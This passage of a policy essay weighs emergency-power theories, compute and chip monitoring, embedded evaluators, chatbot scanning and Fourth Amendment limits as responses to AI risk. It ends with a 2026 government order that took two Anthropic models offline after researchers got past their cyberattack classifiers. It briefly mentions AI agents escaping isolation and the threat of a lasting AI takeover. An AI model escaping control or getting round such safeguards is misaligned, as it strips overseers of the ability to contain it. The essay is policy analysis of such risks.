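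Schmitt took the opposite extreme in *Political Theology* (1922), which opens its argument, in Schwab's translation, with "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." By an exception, he meant a crisis so severe that the state suspends its whole legal order to survive. He argued that nobody can list such crises in advance or say what they will require, so a constitution can at most name the person who will act. He also argued that legal rules presuppose normal conditions, and that somebody has to decide whether those conditions exist. In his view, the same sovereign decides whether an emergency has begun, what to do about it and when it is over.

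Germany had something close to this in Article 48 of the Weimar constitution, which let the president take the measures necessary to restore public order. In 1923 a military commander used it to forbid Saxony's parliament to meet. The constitution called for a law to set the details and limits of these powers, but Schmitt noted in June 1926 that the legislature had still not passed one.

Schmitt sided with the Nazis after 1933 and defended Hitler's killings of political opponents, but some objections to his theory do not depend on that history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Carl Schmitt* points out that a law can set conditions for declaring an emergency and limits on what officials may do in it. And if no legal test constrains whoever decides on the exception, that person can call anything an exception.

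Few AI shutdowns would meet Schmitt's own definition of the exception. He distinguished it from ordinary police emergency measures, and an order to switch off a data center leaves the rest of the law in force. His theory is mostly relevant to the training run, where someone has to judge whether conditions are normal before any harm has happened. An official who wants the power will seldom judge that they are.

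### Acting first and answering later

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that a ruler could act for the public good without legal authority, and sometimes against the law. He called this power prerogative. The standard example is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire next door. Locke allowed prerogative because a legislature may not be sitting, is too large to move quickly, and cannot foresee everything. The ruler may use it until the legislature can conveniently meet and deal with the matter.

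The runaway agents closely resemble Locke's fire. An official who cut the power to an innocent company's servers to stop the agents from spreading would be acting like one who pulled down an innocent man's house to stop a fire. The training run is different, because a legislature can meet many times in a year and people have already foreseen the danger. Lawmakers who know about the training run and do nothing may be making a terrible mistake, but Locke's argument applied only to lawmakers who could not act in time.

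Locke also warned that good rulers who exceed the law with the people's approval leave precedents for bad successors to exploit. If the ruler and the people disagree about whether a use of prerogative was proper, he wrote, there is "no judge on earth" to settle it, and the people can only "appeal to heaven", which in practice means revolt.

*Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003) proposes a way for the public to judge emergency actions without a revolution. An official who believes a catastrophe requires breaking the law does so, admits it openly and waits for the public's verdict. The public can ratify the act, for instance by reelecting the official or having its representatives grant immunity. It can also punish the official through impeachment, prosecution or lawsuits. Gross's example is the police torturing a suspect to find a bomb in a crowded shopping mall. The ban on torture stays absolute,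 and the officers have a reason to hesitate because they cannot be sure of forgiveness. Gross prefers this to stretching the law, because the changes tend to outlast the crisis.

For Gross, the emergency begins when an official is willing to risk punishment and ends with the official's act. Ackerman objects that the lawlessness may continue, because officials who have treated it as a virtue during one panic have every reason to create more panic and keep breaking the law.

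AI makes the proposal harder to apply. Gross's police officers carry out the act themselves, whereas an official who wants to shut down a data center needs its staff to cooperate, and they can refuse an order that the official admits is illegal. The public also has to be able to judge the result, which it could do with the runaway agents because their damage would be visible. But if an official illegally halted the training run and nothing bad happened, voters could not tell whether the official had prevented a disaster or raised a false alarm. With the bypassed model, a full public explanation might teach more people how to use the bypass.

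### Legislatures, courts and the president

Ackerman's own solution keeps emergencies within the law and makes them steadily harder to prolong. The executive may act alone for a week, or up to two if the legislature is not in session. A simple majority can then continue the emergency for two or three months. Extending it by another two months requires 60 percent of the votes, the next two-month extension requires 70 percent, and every later one requires 80 percent. Opposition parties get a majority on the oversight committees, which have access to all the government's documents. Few measures keep the support of 80 percent of a legislature for long, so most emergencies would end within about seven months. South Africa has a simpler version, in which extensions beyond roughly the first four months need 60 percent.

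Under Ackerman's scheme, an emergency can begin only after an actual attack that kills many people and threatens to recur. He rejected the looser test of a "clear and present danger" because security services always report that some danger is near, and their reports are secret. His scheme would cover none of the three AI cases as described, because the July attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, the bypass may not have harmed anyone yet, and the danger from the training run is a forecast.

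Ackerman was willing to wait for an attack because he thought terrorists might kill millions of people but could not replace the government. The state would survive, and its task would be to reassure the public and prevent a second strike. The same reasoning applies to a model that helps someone release a pathogen. It fails for AI systems that take lasting control, since there might be no working government left to declare the emergency. Ackerman accepted that a threat to the state's existence could call for much broader powers, and defenders of emergency powers over AI would say that a lasting AI takeover is such a threat.

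A legislature could drop Ackerman's requirement of an attack and keep his rising majorities, but a government could then hold emergency powers on and off for as long as anyone was training dangerous models. After an emergency lapses, Ackerman would let the required majority fall again on the same schedule by which it rose. A government with 55 percent of the seats could therefore hold the powers for two months, lose them for two months because it could not reach 60 percent, and then start again.

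The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule would trust the executive instead. Posner's *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11* (2013) argues that the executive can act more decisively and secretly than Congress or the courts, and has staff with experience of security threats. Presidents also answer to voters, who can see whether attacks happen even when the methods used to fight terrorism are secret. *Foolish Deference* (2007), Huq's review of Posner and Vermeule's book, summarizes their view that courts become more likely to strike the wrong balance in a crisis, while executives do not.

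Deference begins and ends with the emergency, so much depends on who decides whether there is one. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule mention, without endorsing, a procedure in which judges first find that an emergency exists and then permit any executive action that has a rational basis. Huq objects that the executive has an interest in depicting a threat as a continuous crisis. The American record supports this worry. By Posner's own account, courts did little to constrain the executive for five years or more after the September 11 attacks.

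The case for deferring to the executive is good when AI agents have escaped control and hours matter. It is much weaker for the training run. A court has months to hear evidence, and the executive may have no advantage in expertise because most of the people who understand the model work for the company. Voters could not check the results either, because they would see a year without a catastrophe whether the policy had worked or there had never been any danger.

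### A danger without an end date

Ackerman warned in 2004 that a war on terrorism would never end. Nobody would sign a surrender, and a defeated network could reappear under another name. Declaring AI risk over may be even harder. Stopping one set of agents ends one incident, but people still know how to build more, and the compute they need for a given level of ability falls every year. The danger might pass if researchers found a reliable way to make advanced models safe and to verify that they had done so, but no government can predict when that would happen.

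Schmitt's 1926 article distinguishes two kinds of dictatorship. A commissarial dictatorship suspends parts of a constitutional order to restore it. A sovereign dictatorship uses unlimited power to create a new order, and when a revolutionary party holds that power, the party itself decides when the new order has arrived. An emergency power used against the runaway agents would be commissarial in spirit, because officials would stop the agents and companies would go back to what they were doing before. A government that used emergency powers against dangerous training runs in general would have nothing to restore, because it considers the earlier situation, in which companies trained what they liked, dangerous. It would be building a new system of control, possibly a good one, under a power meant for temporary interruptions.

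Under theories that rely on a return to normal, emergency powers therefore either expire while the danger continues or last as long as it does. A Roman dictator's term would expire, and so would an emergency under Ackerman's scheme without very broad support. Deference to the executive would continue and become the way the country is governed. Gross's proposal has the public judge each illegal act separately, but this does not solve the problem. An agency that illegally halted training runs every few months would be asking the public to ratify a policy, which democracies can already do by passing a law.

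*The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, a 2023 article in The New Republic, shows how easily an emergency order can outlast its expiry date. It argued that the president could reasonably declare a national emergency immediately, while granting that "godlike" AI might be years away. The president would place government-paid directors on the boards of AI companies. They would have no vote but could see every internal document on AI development. Congress could override the order. Otherwise, it would expire after a year unless the directors identified national security concerns and the secretary of defense reviewed them. The article added that if the Supreme Court ruled against the president, ignoring the ruling was an option in a true emergency.

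If President Biden had taken this advice in the spring of 2023, the order would have needed three renewals by the end of 2026. Directors whose job was to look for security concerns at a frontier AI company would very likely have found some every year.

### Standing rules and a narrow emergency power

One reply is to stop treating the lasting part of the risk as an emergency. A legislature can govern training runs by ordinary statute, using reports, tests, inspections and perhaps licenses, and reserve emergency power for acute events such as runaway agents. Ordinary laws, such as food safety rules, need no end date.

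Posner's essay, which defends executive discretion, gives this reply some support. Posner was answering another legal scholar, Stephen Holmes, who argued that people do better by following rules even in an emergency. Holmes had watched two nurses prepare a blood transfusion for his badly injured daughter. One read the blood type from the bag and the other from her chart, then they swapped and repeated the check. Posner replied that rules like this suit recurring situations, because experience shows which mistakes to guard against, while discretion suits unusual situations.

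By that standard, much of what governments fear from AI calls for rules. Companies routinely begin training runs, and people keep finding ways around safeguards. Even escapes by AI agents have happened before. A rule that any breach of isolation stops the run would have prevented OpenAI's staff from mistakenly deciding on June 27 to let the tests continue, though it would also stop some runs needlessly.

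Emergency law can be specific too. Canada's Emergencies Act has separate provisions for natural disasters, threats to public order, international crises and war. Parliament must renew a public order emergency every 30 days but a war emergency only every 120. A legislature could write similar provisions for AI incidents, with their own triggers and time limits. The training run would stay under ordinary law, since a year is long enough for notice, a hearing and an appeal. The bypassed model would normally stay under ordinary law as well, and a regulator would order the company to fix it. The bypass would become an emergency if there were evidence that someone was using it to build a weapon and the company could not close it quickly.

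This division solves the problem of the missing end date, but it does not make the controls any milder. Barnett's proposal to interview AI researchers regularly about their work would be as intrusive under a statute as under an emergency decree, and the statute might never expire. Ordinary legislation has the advantages of open debate, full review by the courts and the possibility of repeal. The narrow emergency power may also expand. Gross describes how Israeli officials came to use emergency orders to end strikes when nothing was urgent, because doing so was easier than negotiating.

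Defenders of broader emergency powers can reasonably reply that legislatures may not pass the ordinary law until after the first disaster. Vermeule's study of emergency lawmaking drew on three statutes: the authorization of military force that Congress passed three days after the September 11 attacks, the Patriot Act, which it passed about six weeks after them, and Britain's Terrorism Act 2006, which followed the London bombings of July 2005. Vermeule chose these laws because they were responses to emergencies, so they cannot show that legislatures never act earlier. California's legislature did act earlier when it passed its law on frontier AI, but that law mainly requires companies to write reports. Three months after the attack on Hugging Face, Congress had still passed no rules on stopping AI systems.

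A law passed late would not necessarily be harsh. Vermeule argues that the pressures of an emergency can lead legislators to hand over too little power as well as too much, with no consistent tendency either way. Critics of emergency lawmaking often assume that frightened legislators hand over too much.

How much this matters depends on the first disaster. If it resembles a terrorist attack, the legislature can still act afterward, though people will have died because it waited. If it is a lasting loss of human control, the legislature may never get the chance to act. The counter-reply is therefore strongest for the worst outcomes, but even there it doesn't establish that the executive should take the power itself, because if the executive may act whenever the legislature has declined to, the legislature can never refuse it anything. Weimar's experience with Article 48 also shows the danger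 of granting the power now and leaving the limits for later.

Lawmakers who are unwilling to regulate training runs might still accept a power that the government could use only after AI agents escape, since it would burden companies little before then. That power would deal with the runaway agents, but a government that feared the training run would still have to persuade the legislature to act. It would have a year to do so, and it might fail.

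## Monitoring chips, training runs, companies and users

A government has to know that a dangerous training run is happening before it can persuade a legislature to halt it. It could find out by monitoring chips, reading the developer's reports or placing inspectors inside the company. Once the model is in use, the government could also monitor users. These methods differ greatly in whom they expose. A list of chip owners mostly records what large companies have bought, while a program that scans chatbot conversations can cover the private writing of more than a billion people.

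### Chips

A chip registry lists who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, suggest building one from the records of manufacturers and distributors and sending inspectors to data centers to check the inventory. Neither step needs new technology. Officials could use the registry to see how much compute a company has and estimate roughly how large a model it could train, but they couldn't use it to see what the chips are doing.

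Owners can resell or smuggle chips, so some registry entries will be wrong. A remote location check can catch these errors. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times how long the chip takes to return it with a digital signature that no other chip can produce. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers per second. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 2,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers of cable. A slow connection can make a chip look farther away than it is. To make a distant chip look near, someone would have to steal its signing key. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated such checks on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

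The Chip Security Act, the American proposal for location checks, aims to stop chips from being smuggled to China. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that go abroad. The department could choose between methods such as location signals and inspections. Rehman objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", so an owner who knows when inspectors are coming could move chips in or out beforehand.

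Industry and lawmakers disagreed about whether the checks would work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By December 8, the House's annual defense bill contained the Act, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the bill within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

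Even if it passes, the Act would give the government little information about American training runs, because it covers chips that leave the country. It also would not give officials a way to turn chips off. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause under which nothing in the bill requires a kill switch or geofencing, which would disable chips outside a permitted area.

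More ambitious designs would build the reporting into the hardware. A secure component could count the operations that a cluster of chips performs and send officials a signed total, without revealing the model or its training data. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave this kind of hardware their lowest rating for readiness.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that location checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. This is believable for chips in data centers, which are industrial sites that anyone can find on a map, but less believable for a graphics card in a bedroom, because its location is somebody's home.

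### Training runs

Officials can estimate the compute used to train a model by assuming about six operations per weight for each token (word fragment) in the training data. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those weights count. A model that uses all of its 500 billion weights and trains on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25 operations, slightly below California's threshold of 10^26. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 100,000 chips need about a month to reach the threshold. Few buildings can house that many chips, so a reporting rule can exempt nearly everyone who owns a computer.

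The United States had such a reporting rule for about a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered the owners of very large computing clusters. LawAI found that the Commerce Department had begun requiring reports by the end of January 2024 but had not published details of what companies had to submit. Opponents argued that the Defense Production Act, on which the order relied, was meant to support production, not restrict it, and that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI thought both arguments were legally dubious.

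In September 2024 the department proposed making the duty routine by requiring quarterly reports from developers planning large training runs. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the proposal became a final rule. No court had decided whether the Act allowed the reporting requirement.

California's law, which applies the same threshold, now does some of this. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 training operations, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. In the United States Congress, AI legislation had largely stalled by late November 2026, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected that to change when Democrats took control of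 both chambers in January.

Anthropic proposed a federal rule of its own in June. It would set a threshold of 10^25 operations and cover companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Quartz (2026). Those companies would publish a risk report at least every six months. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that Anthropic wants the criteria to eventually depend on what models can do instead of compute. That would track the danger more closely but make monitoring harder, because officials can calculate compute from a company's chips and electricity use but have to test a model to find out what it can do.

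Training reports contain almost no information about private individuals. They include trade secrets and descriptions of how a company guards its weights, so the main worry is that a competitor or a foreign intelligence service might steal the reports from the government.

### Companies

Inspectors learn things that a company would leave out of its reports or does not know. On June 27, a duty team at OpenAI decided to let its agents' test run continue. An inspector in the room could have objected, or at least told someone outside the company.

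*We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something close to this. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei wanted companies to slow down together, and none will believe the others are slowing down unless an outsider can verify it. He committed Anthropic to this step at once and asked governments to require it of the other companies.

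Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work in October. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), says the team has six researchers, with company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

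These terms are better than those METR had that month when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In that assessment, the company could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the key evidence. Some of that evidence might still have been redacted under the narrower list, because it may have concerned model architectures.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in banking regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, rejected the comparison in a CNBC interview summarized by 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Bank supervisors can order a bank to drop a line of business, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases can close it. The evaluators can only investigate and report. Hill said the evaluators look much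 like an internal compliance department if the companies choose them, control what they see and can ignore their conclusions.

Hill is right about the powers, but publicity alone puts some pressure on companies. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report became public because Anthropic had given outsiders access. Hill also conceded that bank supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses, that critics often accuse them of being too close to the banks, and that constant supervision favors large firms that can afford it.

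Money could weaken the evaluators' independence. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build up evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. Anthropic's June proposal for legislation would set up a system to rate and assign evaluators, so that companies could not choose a lenient one.

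The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. Its testing agreements with five developers cover models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In August, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only selected companies would see the framework for vetting models, so the public cannot judge how strict the government's own testing is.

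Monitoring inside the companies affects individuals, because an evaluator with an employee's access can read colleagues' messages and watch them make mistakes. Engineers who expect their messages to appear in a public report may stop writing down their doubts, and the evaluators would then lose some of their best evidence. Evaluators may also see customer data, since Anthropic has a redaction category for it.

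### Users

Governments can ask cloud providers to check who is renting their machines. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identities of foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist cyberattacks. It had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration ended. Some developers also check their customers. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organizations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before they can build products on some of its advanced models.

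To find out what customers are doing, companies scan conversations with automated classifiers and pass some of the flagged ones to human reviewers. In August 2025 OpenAI disclosed that it may refer a conversation to the police if reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It said it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy.

Scanning has caught serious misuse. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about thirty organizations. It banned the accounts and notified the organizations affected.

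Scanning can also detect danger without preventing it. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user in Canada over violent conversations. Staff discussed alerting the police, but the company decided the case did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent threat. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI later changed its criteria for referring users to the police.

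A lower threshold puts more innocent people in police files. Because mass murderers are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose that 1,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are planning an atrocity, and that a classifier finds 99 percent of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. It would produce 990 correct alerts and about 120,000 false ones, so more than 99 percent of the people it flagged would be harmless. Human reviewers could dismiss most of the false alerts, but only by reading the conversations of about 120,000 innocent people.

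Scanning can still be useful. A company can give a doubtful alert a mild response, such as having the model refuse to answer or limiting the account, and call the police only for the few cases that remain after review. But the numbers are a strong argument against a law that would send every alert straight to the government.

### When the danger fits on a home computer

A government can learn about frontier training by monitoring a few data centers while leaving ordinary people alone, but only as long as dangerous models need data centers. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers from monitoring, but they make exceptions if advanced models have already spread or dangerous work comes to need very little compute.

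A good gaming card performs very roughly 10^14 useful operations per second, or 3 × 10^21 in a year. A training run of 10^26 operations is about 33,000 times larger. If compute needs keep falling 3-fold to 60-fold a year, the range Barnett cited in *The Closing Window*, a single card could train an equally capable model in a year-long run about nine and a half years from now at the slow rate, or about two and a half years from now at the fast one. This is a crude extrapolation, since gaming cards have little memory and past rates may not continue. If a developer publishes the weights, people could run such a model at home sooner, because running a model takes far less compute than training it.

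Barnett and colleagues rated how ready various kinds of monitoring were in 2025. "High" means no technological hurdles remain, "medium" means significant effort is needed, and "low" means no working prototype exists or important details are undefined. The last column shows who would be monitored.

| Measure | Readiness in 2025 | Who comes under observation |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | High | Chipmakers and buyers |
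| Inspecting data centers | High | Data center owners |
| Location checks built into chips | Low | Chip owners |
| AI systems that audit developers | Low | Developers and their staff |
| Tracking key researchers | High | Researchers, including where they are |
| Monitoring researchers' computers and work | Medium | Researchers |
| Monitoring or restricting home computers | Low | Potentially anyone with a computer |

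The H100 demonstrations have made the table's rating for location checks out of date. The rest of the table is discouraging for anyone who hopes technology will protect privacy. Automated auditors could look for prohibited work without showing a company's secrets to a person, but they were not ready. A government that panicked would probably use methods that were ready, such as following researchers around.

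Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* takes this logic to an extreme. It asks what a civilization would have to do if some easily made technology could destroy it. In its scenario, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software would interpret the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station", who could question the wearer or send the police. People could take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. The mock-patriotic names suggest that Bostrom expected readers to find the scheme repellent.

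Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe calculated in Aeon in 2021 that if monitoring one person with the device cost about $140 a year, governments could monitor everyone on Earth for less than 1 percent of world output. That would be about $1.15 trillion a year for today's population of roughly 8.2 billion. They added that the system might pay for itself through ordinary law enforcement. But the $140 is a hypothetical figure rather than a forecast, and it leaves out whatever people would stop saying or doing because somebody might be watching.

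Bostrom acknowledged that a despotic government could use such surveillance to entrench itself. Monitoring would also have to be almost universal, because dangerous people would go to any country that refused the tags.

The freedom tag also has a more practical defect for AI, because its camera could show someone mixing chemicals but could not distinguish someone running a dangerous model at home from someone doing ordinary work at a computer. The AI version would be software on every capable computer that inspected the programs the computer ran. To recognize an illicit model under a harmless name, the software would need access to nearly everything on the machine, including diaries and letters to lawyers. Skilled users would disable it, so only other people would be monitored.

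If a home computer could cause mass death, some people would still prefer the tag. Barnett and colleagues draw the more useful lesson that overseeing AI development and its key inputs now could reduce government intrusion later, because controlling dangerous AI after its release would take far more invasive measures. That is a good privacy argument for a chip registry, and civil libertarians should take it seriously.

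However, a chip registry does not stop researchers from finding ways to train a model with less computing power. To keep dangerous training out of reach of home computers indefinitely, the state would also have to restrict that research and monitor the people who do it. Otherwise the registry would only delay dangerous training on home computers. The delay could still be very valuable if governments and companies used it to repair vulnerable software and prepare for pandemics, so that a dangerous model would do less harm once it reached the public. If they did not, the state would face the same choice about home computers a few years later.

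### What the Fourth Amendment allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and officials usually need a warrant to search private premises. But since *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967) and its companion case, inspectors have been able to get a warrant to inspect a business by showing that the inspection follows reasonable standards, without evidence that the particular business has broken the law.

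The government can inspect businesses in some closely regulated industries without a warrant. *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a junkyard, allows this if the government has a substantial interest, the inspections are necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law limits them enough to substitute for a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public.

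Frontier AI developers would have trouble making the hotels' argument, especially since several have warned for years that their product could be catastrophic. They could, however, point out that their industry has no long history of close regulation. A legislature can avoid the dispute by copying the remedy in *Patel* and giving companies a quick hearing before they have to comply. Los Angeles had required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, and the Court objected that hotels had no chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker. In an emergency, such as AI agents breaking into other companies' computers, the usual exception for urgent circumstances would probably let officials in without a warrant.

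*Patel* protected the hotel's privacy, which is separate from its guests' privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Court applied this to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialed telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Read literally, the doctrine would let officials collect every chatbot conversation without a warrant, because users send their conversations to a company.

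*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) makes that reading hard to defend. Investigators had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had used, with 12,898 location points. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining them was a search and generally required a warrant. It emphasized that the records were revealing and comprehensive, and that a phone creates them automatically, without any real choice by its owner. Chatbot conversations can reveal more than a location history, since people describe their illnesses and fears in them. But users choose to type them, and living without a chatbot is easier than living without a phone. The contents of messages have traditionally had stronger protection than records about them, which should help users. Someone who rents a thousand chips from a cloud provider has a much weaker claim, because the account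 records look more like the bank records in *Miller*.

*Carpenter* leaves two gaps in Fourth Amendment protection that matter for catastrophic risk. The Court said it was not considering collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security, and a government would describe a search for AI-assisted weapons in those terms. And under *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect foreigners abroad who have no substantial connection to the United States, a group that includes many users of American chatbots.

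The Fourth Amendment also restrains only the government and those acting for it. When OpenAI scans conversations on its own initiative and reports one to the police, the scan is ordinarily a private search that needs no warrant. If Congress ordered the company to scan, a court could treat the company as the government's agent. Federal law on child sexual abuse material avoids this problem by requiring online services to report the material they find but not to search for it. Under a similar law for chatbots, what the government learned would depend on how thoroughly each company chose to scan.

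Requiring everyone to wear a freedom tag would almost certainly fail these tests. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Court struck down roadblocks where police stopped cars without suspicion to look for drugs, but said that a suitable roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack would almost certainly be lawful. By that reasoning, a court might uphold a brief search of many people while AI agents were out of human control, but permanent surveillance against the general danger of AI would be much harder to justify.

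### What earlier surveillance cost and what it found

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, that showed how much telephone and internet data the agency was collecting. Because people learned of the surveillance that month while the surveillance itself stayed the same, researchers could test whether the knowledge alone made people more cautious.

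Jonathon Penney's 2016 study of Wikipedia tracked monthly views of 48 English-language articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, for 32 months from January 2012. Average views fell by almost 20 percent after the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance. Views had been rising before the disclosures and declined afterward, which suggests a lasting effect. Comparison groups of other articles did not show the same drop. But the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures and made the later fall look larger than it was.

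In a 2014 paper, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker tracked Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries and had people rate how likely each term was to get a searcher into trouble. Searches for terms people thought might cause trouble with the American government fell relative to the others, but only by a few percent. Outside the United States, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms. Google's public data are an index rather than a count of searches, so the paper is better evidence that a chilling effect exists than of its exact size.

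Both studies measured lawful curiosity, which a free society wants to protect. Their results apply best to the scanning of chatbot conversations. The effect there could be larger, since chatbot users usually have an account and explain why they are asking. It could also be smaller, because users may already assume that the company is watching. Scanning by the company alone might deter them less than scanning that feeds a police database, but neither study can separate the two effects. The studies have almost no bearing on chip registries, because requiring a data center to report how many chips it owns gives people no reason to stop reading about subjects like the Taliban.

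The best-known evidence on the benefits of monitoring comes from a January 2014 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency. The report examined the NSA's bulk collection of American telephone records, which showed who had called whom, when and for how long. Board members had access to classified material and reviewed the successes that intelligence agencies credited to the program. They found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made "a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". It had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect, who had sent money to a Somali militant group, but he was not planning an attack and the FBI might have found him anyway. The board concluded, by three votes to two, that the program lacked a valid legal basis and should end, and Congress ended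 it in 2015.

The finding is a strong argument against collecting everyone's data in the hope of finding a few plotters, but it applies less well to chatbots. Telephone records show only that two people spoke, whereas a chatbot conversation can contain a request for help with a nerve agent. Anthropic's discovery of the Chinese hacking group shows that scanning such content can work. The same board also judged a more targeted NSA program much more favorably, finding in July 2014 that collection aimed at particular foreigners abroad had been valuable and had contributed to more than a quarter of the agency's reports on international terrorism.

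Defenders of AI monitoring can also argue, as the two dissenting members did about telephone records, that counting foiled plots is a poor way to value a tool against rare disasters, since a program can go years without success and then prevent one. This is true, but it would justify any surveillance program unless its supporters also had to say what success would look like. Supporters of monitoring data centers can do that, because an inspector can compare the chips in a building with those in the registry and find, for example, that 10,000 are missing.

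## Ordering a model offline: the June 2026 directive to Anthropic

Monitoring helps only if a government can act on what it learns. In June 2026, American officials learned of a weakness in Anthropic's two newest models, and within a day a Commerce Department order had taken both offline worldwide. The order was a suspension rather than a seizure, since Anthropic kept the weights, the chips and its staff. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the US government had never before used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market.

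### From release to restoration

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the best human experts. Only a small group of partners working on cyber defense received it. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks like help with a cyberattack. If those safeguards failed, Fable 5's users might get some of Mythos 5's abilities.

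On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to report how its researchers had got past some of the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe.

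A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own employees, access to either model without a license. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing the models when it lost access.

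The government restored access in stages. On June 26 a second letter allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again and exempted foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It did not mention exemptions for Fable 5. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew all the controls, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the order.

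### Two accounts of the bypass

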